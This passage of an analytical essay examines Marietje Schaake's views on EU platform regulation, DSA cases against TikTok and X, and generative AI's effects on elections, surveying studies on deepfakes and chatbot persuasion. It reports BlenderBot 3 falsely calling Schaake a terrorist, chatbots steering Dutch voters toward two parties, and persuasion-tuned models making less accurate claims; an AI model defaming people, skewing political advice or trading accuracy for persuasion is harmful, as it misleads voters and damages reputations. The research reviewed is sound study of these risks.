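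A national court took less than two weeks to annul Romania's presidential vote. The Commission, which has the power to look inside TikTok's recommender, opened proceedings against the company on 17 December 2024, after Romanian authorities had reported large disinformation campaigns and the use of bots. It was investigating whether TikTok had properly assessed and reduced the risk that people would manipulate the recommender, and how it had handled paid political content. Romanians elected a president in May 2025, but the investigation was still unfinished after 22 months. In October 2026 the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

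The Commission has moved further on other harms. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's recommender breaches the DSA by leading users into a "rabbit hole" of similar, harmful videos, and told the company to change its feed. Newsring's *TikTok riscă amendă de 6% din cifra de afaceri pentru practici periculoase* (2026) describes this as the first such finding against a social network's recommender. The finding matters for Romania too because it shows that the Commission will treat a recommender's design as a possible breach, although a case about repetitive videos doesn't require the Commission to prove anything about votes.

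### Is firmer enforcement censorship?

Schaake said on the podcast that there is "no ground" for the accusation. She argued that the DSA does not determine what people may say, but makes platforms act against speech that other laws already prohibit and, in extreme situations, against disinformation that threatens public health or an election. She added that an administration that detains students over critical opinion pieces is in no position to lecture Europe.

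She is right about illegal speech but understates the rest of the law. The duty to assess and reduce risks to elections applies every year, with or without an emergency, and can cover lawful posts. It also gives the Commission broad discretion to decide whether a platform has done enough, as Tech Policy Press' *The Far Right's War on Content Moderation Comes to Europe* acknowledges. A company might therefore suppress legitimate political content to be safe.

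The critics' best example is a letter that Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner in charge of the DSA, sent Musk in August 2024. Breton reminded him of X's duties just before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on the platform. According to Fortune (2025), a US official later accused Breton of using the law to threaten Musk. The Commission said at the time that Breton had not cleared the letter with his colleagues, but it still looked like official pressure over a single political conversation.

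The fine against X is a much weaker example, because none of its three grounds required X to remove a post. The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee nevertheless called the decision a "secret censorship ruling" when it released the text, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. The document is interesting largely because it shows how the Commission limits the restrictions that platforms can put on researchers. A fine in the Romanian case would be harder to defend, since the Commission would have to judge how TikTok handled a political campaign.

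Giving regulators more discretion, as Schaake wants, would make this problem worse. Her complaint that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had urged a commissioner not to talk about a Google competition case also suggests that politics can influence enforcement. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, has examined whether an independent agency should take over the Commission's enforcement of digital law. Such an agency would at least put some distance between enforcement decisions and trade negotiations.

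### Privacy, cost and American pressure

The privacy objection is serious, because a record of the political videos someone watches can reveal how that person votes. Cambridge Analytica also obtained its Facebook data through an academic. Schaake's answer, that companies use privacy law as an excuse, fairly describes some refusals but does not remove the danger. Vetting researchers and using secure systems under Article 40(4) is a better answer. These safeguards slow research down, but the delay is probably justified for internal data. Platforms seem to have less reason to withhold posts that anyone can read.

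An *Economist* article quoted in Techdirt's *digital services act* coverage blamed decades of over-regulation for Europe's dependence on American technology. Schaake and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute had argued almost the opposite in Social Europe's *Europe Is Fighting the Wrong Tech Battle* (2025), saying that deregulation would help the established giants more than European start-ups. They have the better case on the DSA, because its heaviest duties fall on services with 45 million users, which few European companies have, and a law from 2022 cannot explain decades of weakness. ITIF's *The X Fine Highlights Europe's Growing Regulatory Overreach* (2025) made a narrower but stronger complaint. It called the fine on X arbitrary because an official had reportedly said that no "simple economic formula" lay behind it. The Commission must by law consider the gravity and duration of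 a breach, and the General Court can change the amount, but a company still cannot easily predict what it will owe.

American pressure began well before Trump's second term. While the EU was still negotiating its digital laws, the Biden administration complained that they singled out American companies. Schaake replied in *US pushes back on EU's proposed laws impacting US tech companies* that any law for the largest companies would catch many American ones, as a consequence of their success. (She was discussing "gatekeeper" rules, which she attributed to the DSA but which belong to its sister law on competition, the Digital Markets Act.)

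The pressure is now much heavier. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries that enforce digital regulation (Geese, 2025, *Europe Cannot Wait to Fight Trump's Assault on Democracy*). That December, less than three weeks after the fine against X, the State Department said it would deny visas to Breton and four anti-disinformation campaigners (Bahgat, 2025, *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules*). Two of the campaigners lead HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. Some of the consequences of enforcement therefore fell on private citizens who had not imposed the fine.

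Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Symbolic Regulation* (2025) argued that the EU should not enforce the DSA for now. Schaake's reply would apply here too, that a law the Commission suspends under threat loses its authority and makes the next threat more attractive. Events since favour her view, though not conclusively. The Commission has kept bringing cases, and its spokesperson said in September 2026 that he did not expect the X case to damage trade talks with Washington. The General Court may matter more than either government, because if it annuls the decision against X, the Commission will lose its first ruling penalising a platform for shutting researchers out.

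## How great a danger does she see in generative AI, and what has happened in elections since?

Rules on how platforms rank and moderate other people's content only partly cover generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. Schaake has warned about this technology since 2021. Elections were never her only concern, and since 2024 she has put more weight on the power of the companies that own the tools.

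### Her warnings, from 2021 to 2026

In *The dangers of deepfakes and the need for norms around trust*, a 2021 video comment, Schaake said that a fake Tom Cruise looked more convincing than earlier fakes of Barack Obama or Vladimir Putin. She thought the technology became dangerous when people could not tell trustworthy messages from manipulated ones, and added that they already failed to recognise machine-written text.

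A year later, a chatbot falsely called Schaake herself a terrorist. Jen King, a colleague at Stanford, had asked Meta's research chatbot BlenderBot 3 who is a terrorist. It gave Schaake's full name, said that some governments and two international organisations considered her one, and then described her political career correctly, according to The New York Times' *What Can You Do When A.I. Lies About You?* (2023). Meta explained that the model had combined two unrelated pieces of information. The company also sent a journalist a screenshot in which the same chatbot denied that she was a terrorist. People defamed by a chatbot may therefore struggle to reproduce the false statement, let alone get it corrected.

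Schaake could easily disprove the claim. In The Daily Dot's *'AI cannot be an excuse'*, she said she worried more about people who can't, such as those living under repressive governments. She asked for independent oversight and for quality thresholds that products must meet before release. Joelle Pineau, who ran fundamental AI research at Meta, had defended public demonstrations as the way to make such systems robust, but Schaake said that "society is not a pool of people to experiment on". She never sued, partly because she didn't know where to start.

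In the video *AI in 2024*, dated 20 December 2023, Schaake (2023) looked ahead to a year in which billions of people could vote. She saw "a lot of question marks" over how disruptive AI would be, and mentioned synthetic media that people can hardly distinguish from the real thing. Her forecast was much milder than many others at the time. She also called job displacement potentially the most devastating effect of AI, and complained that politicians hardly discussed it.

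She was more definite about cloned voices. In a 2024 video on Voice Engine, a voice-cloning product that OpenAI was testing with a limited group, Schaake recalled reading a random paragraph aloud at a small meeting. Shortly afterwards she heard her voice from the loudspeakers, saying things she had never said. She didn't think OpenAI needed a limited release to discover the risks, because somebody had already used a fake Joe Biden voice in automated phone calls. According to Calvet-Bademunt, of the organisation The Future of Free Speech, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received those calls, which discouraged them from voting. Schaake wanted independent assessment of all such products, since one company's caution achieves little if a competitor releases the same kind of product.

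*Making emerging tech safe for democracy*, her article that March with the software entrepreneur Steven Schuurman, was mainly about who understands the technology and mentioned the year's elections as a backdrop (Schaake and Schuurman, 2024). They argued that public officials needed expertise that did not come from lobbyists, because a few companies were accumulating capital, data and knowledge while governments had to regulate systems that even their makers did not fully understand.

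By May 2025, Schaake's main argument had become that adopting AI gives companies ever more power, because digitalisation almost always means privatisation. She made this argument in *Positie Paper Deskundigenbijeenkomst Big Tech en de Weerbaarheid van de Democratische Rechtsstaat* (Schaake, 2025), a paper for the Dutch Senate. She also wrote there that X and TikTok had played an important role in influencing elections in Germany and Romania, but this claim is about platforms, and the paper offers no evidence for it. *De Machtscode* (2026) continues the argument about power. Hoeksteen Boekhandel, a Dutch bookshop, describes it as a pamphlet on the power struggle behind AI, in which each new use in schools, government or the army hands over more democratic control. The bookshop's description does not mention elections.

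These statements contain four claims that need different evidence: synthetic media can deceive voters, people may lose trust in authentic material, chatbots can spread falsehoods about people, and private companies control the tools.

### Did AI deceive voters in 2024?

Generative AI has affected elections far less than many people had feared. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collected evidence from elections around the world and concluded that commentators had overestimated the effects. In India, researchers found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages. The Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. About 6% of the American election misinformation that the News Literacy Project tracked involved AI. Old methods, such as putting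 a real picture in a false context, were much more common.

Simon and Altay also explain why even a good fake might change few votes. Party loyalty, social identity and economic circumstances shape people's choices long before a campaign begins. Campaigns also struggle to reach the undecided. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising in American general elections at zero. In another experiment, campaigners showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads over eight months, with minimal effect.

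The hardest case for them is Slovakia, where a fake recording of a pro-European candidate discussing electoral fraud went viral two days before the 2023 election. The pro-Russian side won. But many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions and sympathised with Russia, which could explain both the result and the recording's popularity. Nobody has shown that the recording decided the election, though it would be hard to rule out.

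Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón (2024) reached a similar conclusion about the European Parliament elections. Their study, *The Generative AI Factor at the Ballot Box*, which the Kofi Annan Foundation published with Democracy Reporting International, drew on researchers in eight member states and found no widespread use of generative AI. Most of the AI content it found was images, often from far-right parties. Regional branches of Germany's AfD posted pictures of young people who did not exist, with reasons for joining the party, and Italy's Lega published 19 posts with AI images.

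Some of the material was more deceptive. TikTok accounts showed three invented relatives of the French politicians Marine Le Pen and Marion Maréchal, and some of the videos drew more than 600,000 views. Former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev shared a fake France 24 report that Emmanuel Macron had cancelled a trip to Kyiv because Ukrainians planned to kill him. The report used AI to imitate a real presenter's voice. Pro-Russian Telegram groups and news outlets passed it on, and it gained significant traction after Medvedev shared it, so much of its audience came from him. This fits a September 2024 statement by the US intelligence community, which Simon and Altay quote, that generative AI was speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them.

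This evidence has two weaknesses. First, researchers can count only the fakes they detect, and Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón warn that even platforms struggle to identify AI content. Second, Simon and Altay argue that mass persuasion would have left traces, such as a gap between polls and results. This argument counts against a large effect, but ordinary polling error would hide a one-point shift, which could decide a close election. Simon and Altay accept this limit and rule out only strong, measurable effects. The evidence from 2024 does little to undermine Schaake's "question marks", since she had not predicted a catastrophe.

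### Forecasts for the American midterms of 2026

A year after the 2024 vote, Linzer and Harper (2025) warned in *Countdown to the Midterms* that the absence of a catastrophe "should not be mistaken for stability". In *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) expected Republicans to use AI much more than Democrats.

Sanders and Schneier based this forecast on what each party was already doing. The Trump White House had made AI-generated memes part of its messaging, and the president had posted AI images of himself as the pope on official accounts. Democrats in Congress were mostly reacting to the administration's moves. Sanders and Schneier argued that if AI even partly improves persuasion and campaign strategy, the party that uses it more could gain a systematic advantage.

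Such open use differs from the deception Schaake warned about, since a picture of the president as the pope is unlikely to fool anyone. Sanders and Schneier also criticised candidates for treating AI as a way to broadcast their likeness and message, when it could help them collect voters' views.

### Do people stop trusting what is real?

Schaake's concern about trust could come true even if few fakes succeed. If any recording might be synthetic, a politician can dismiss a genuine one as AI, an advantage that researchers call the "liar's dividend". Simon and Altay accept that this risk is real but have found little evidence that the excuse works better than ordinary lying. They also describe a small German experiment in which seeing deepfakes made participants find all kinds of media less credible, even after the researchers told them the content was fake.

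Warnings may themselves do some of this damage. *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2025) argues that panic over AI has harmed democracy more than AI imagery has. That comparison is hard to measure, but the concern is reasonable. Simon and Altay cite a survey of eight countries in which 84% of people worried about AI-made fake content, far out of proportion to the number of fakes that researchers found in 2024. Kenya's election showed how quickly people can come to believe that a computer invented the result, and exaggerating what deepfakes can do makes that belief easier.

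### Chatbots as voting advisers

The BlenderBot incident involved one experimental chatbot and was unrelated to any election. But voters now ask much better chatbots about parties and candidates, and those chatbots' mistakes affect more than one person's reputation.

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online voting aids. It found that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, regardless of the user's question, and that one chatbot did so in over 80% (*AP warns*, 2025). A voter whose views matched a smaller party would often have received the wrong answer.

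Most Dutch people did not plan to ask AI for political advice. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports a survey in which 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to do so, compared with 8.4% of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% of older people. If the young keep the habit as they age, the problem will grow. This risk differs from the one Schaake described in her election videos, because these voters know that their advice comes from a machine.

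### Can a chatbot change a vote?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that chatbots can change political opinions, at least among people who agree to talk to them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and rate their agreement with a political position before and after. Models instructed simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points more than in a control group, and those instructed to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the initial change. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

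Opinions about candidates are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarises an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect is small compared with the results on policy issues, but political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one point.

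Chatbots have become more persuasive relative to campaign material as models have improved. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better or worse than a human advocate's video. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. On immigration, the chatbots raised the share of people who supported a policy by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a campaign video. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbots, because the video lasted at most a minute, while a typical conversation ran to seven turns and included over 600 words from the model.

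Another experiment used tougher opponents. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and stood to win cash prizes. The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with coached debaters.

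Changing people's opinions is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after talking to an AI. The conversation made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one study and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed the most minds were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause. This suggests that AI may be more useful to campaigns for getting supporters to act than for converting opponents. However, voting takes more effort than signing a petition, and none of these studies measured it.

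All of these results come from paid surveys. A real voter can close the window, hear the other side's chatbot or never start the conversation. Voters may also become suspicious, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that models persuade people less when they seem politically biased. Simon and Altay's argument that people are hard to reach therefore remains convincing. Their argument that political persuasion is generally weak is less so, because most of their evidence comes from ads and canvassing, and a ten-minute conversation with a well-informed chatbot appears to work better.

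### Who controls the tools?

The experiments make Schaake's claim about private control more concrete, though no election result can confirm or refute it. In 2025 tests by Hackenburg and colleagues, two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by about 3 points in persuasiveness because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial training. That difference is larger than the gain the researchers would expect from ten times as much computing power. A company can thus make its chatbot considerably more persuasive through a training choice that outsiders cannot see. As a reason to care about such choices, Sanders and Schneier point out that Elon Musk has shaped his company's Grok models in his own ideological image.

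Simon and Altay cannot rule out that a company would manipulate voters for political reasons, but they expect outsiders to notice all but the subtlest attempts and punish the company for them. This seems optimistic. Outsiders could find the Dutch chatbots' preference for two parties because anyone can ask them the same question many times, but a slight bias across millions of private conversations would be much harder to detect without access to the company's data. Schaake has demanded this kind of access from platforms since 2020.

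Her focus on a few large companies leaves out small open models, which people can run on their own computers. Hackenburg and colleagues took one such model and used a second model to select its most persuasive replies, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Supervising the large companies would not stop a campaign or a foreign service from doing the same.

### Pledges, labels and the code of practice

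Schaake has supported voluntary promises, including the candidates' pledge against deepfakes, but she does not think they are enough. In her December 2023 video she contrasted the G7's voluntary code with the EU's AI Act, which she praised for being binding. The technology companies' accord for the 2024 elections was also voluntary, and it expired at the end of that year. Her objection to OpenAI's cautious release of Voice Engine applies to such promises too, because they restrain only the companies that make them.

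The AI Act turns part of such promises into law. Article 50 requires AI providers to mark synthetic output in machine-readable form, and requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties.

A label can correct an honest misunderstanding, but it has several weak points:

- Those who want to deceive will leave it out. European far-right parties that had promised labels used almost none in 2024.
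- Platforms cannot reliably add what the maker omitted. Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón found that detection tools for audio and video lagged behind those for images. They nevertheless think platforms could at least check what parties and politicians post, partly by hand, which seems a fair minimum.
- Copies can lose it. Medvedev's fake news report circulated as a recording of a television screen, and a recording like that does not carry over the original file's metadata.
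- Much deception needs no AI. An old photograph with a false caption requires no label at all.
- It may not reduce persuasion. In the 2025 experiment with Claude, one version of the chatbot identified itself as AI, and it was still about as persuasive as the human advocate.

The AI Act also has stricter rules for high-risk systems. The Dutch government counts AI used to influence voting among them, according to a letter to parliament in Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's official publications. A chatbot that a campaign builds to win votes should fall under that description, but a general assistant that gives poor voting advice when asked fits less clearly.

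Schaake has helped write rules for the models themselves. The European Commission describes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a voluntary tool that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it in four working groups. The fourth dealt with internal risk management and governance, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* by CSIS, an American think tank. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Schaake as that group's chair, and *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) lists her with the group among the signatories.

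Her part in a voluntary code is less inconsistent than it looks, because companies that decline to sign must still obey the AI Act, whereas ignoring the 2024 accord broke no law. But her group's rules apply only to the most powerful models, those posing what the Act calls systemic risk, so they probably wouldn't cover a small open model tuned to persuade voters.
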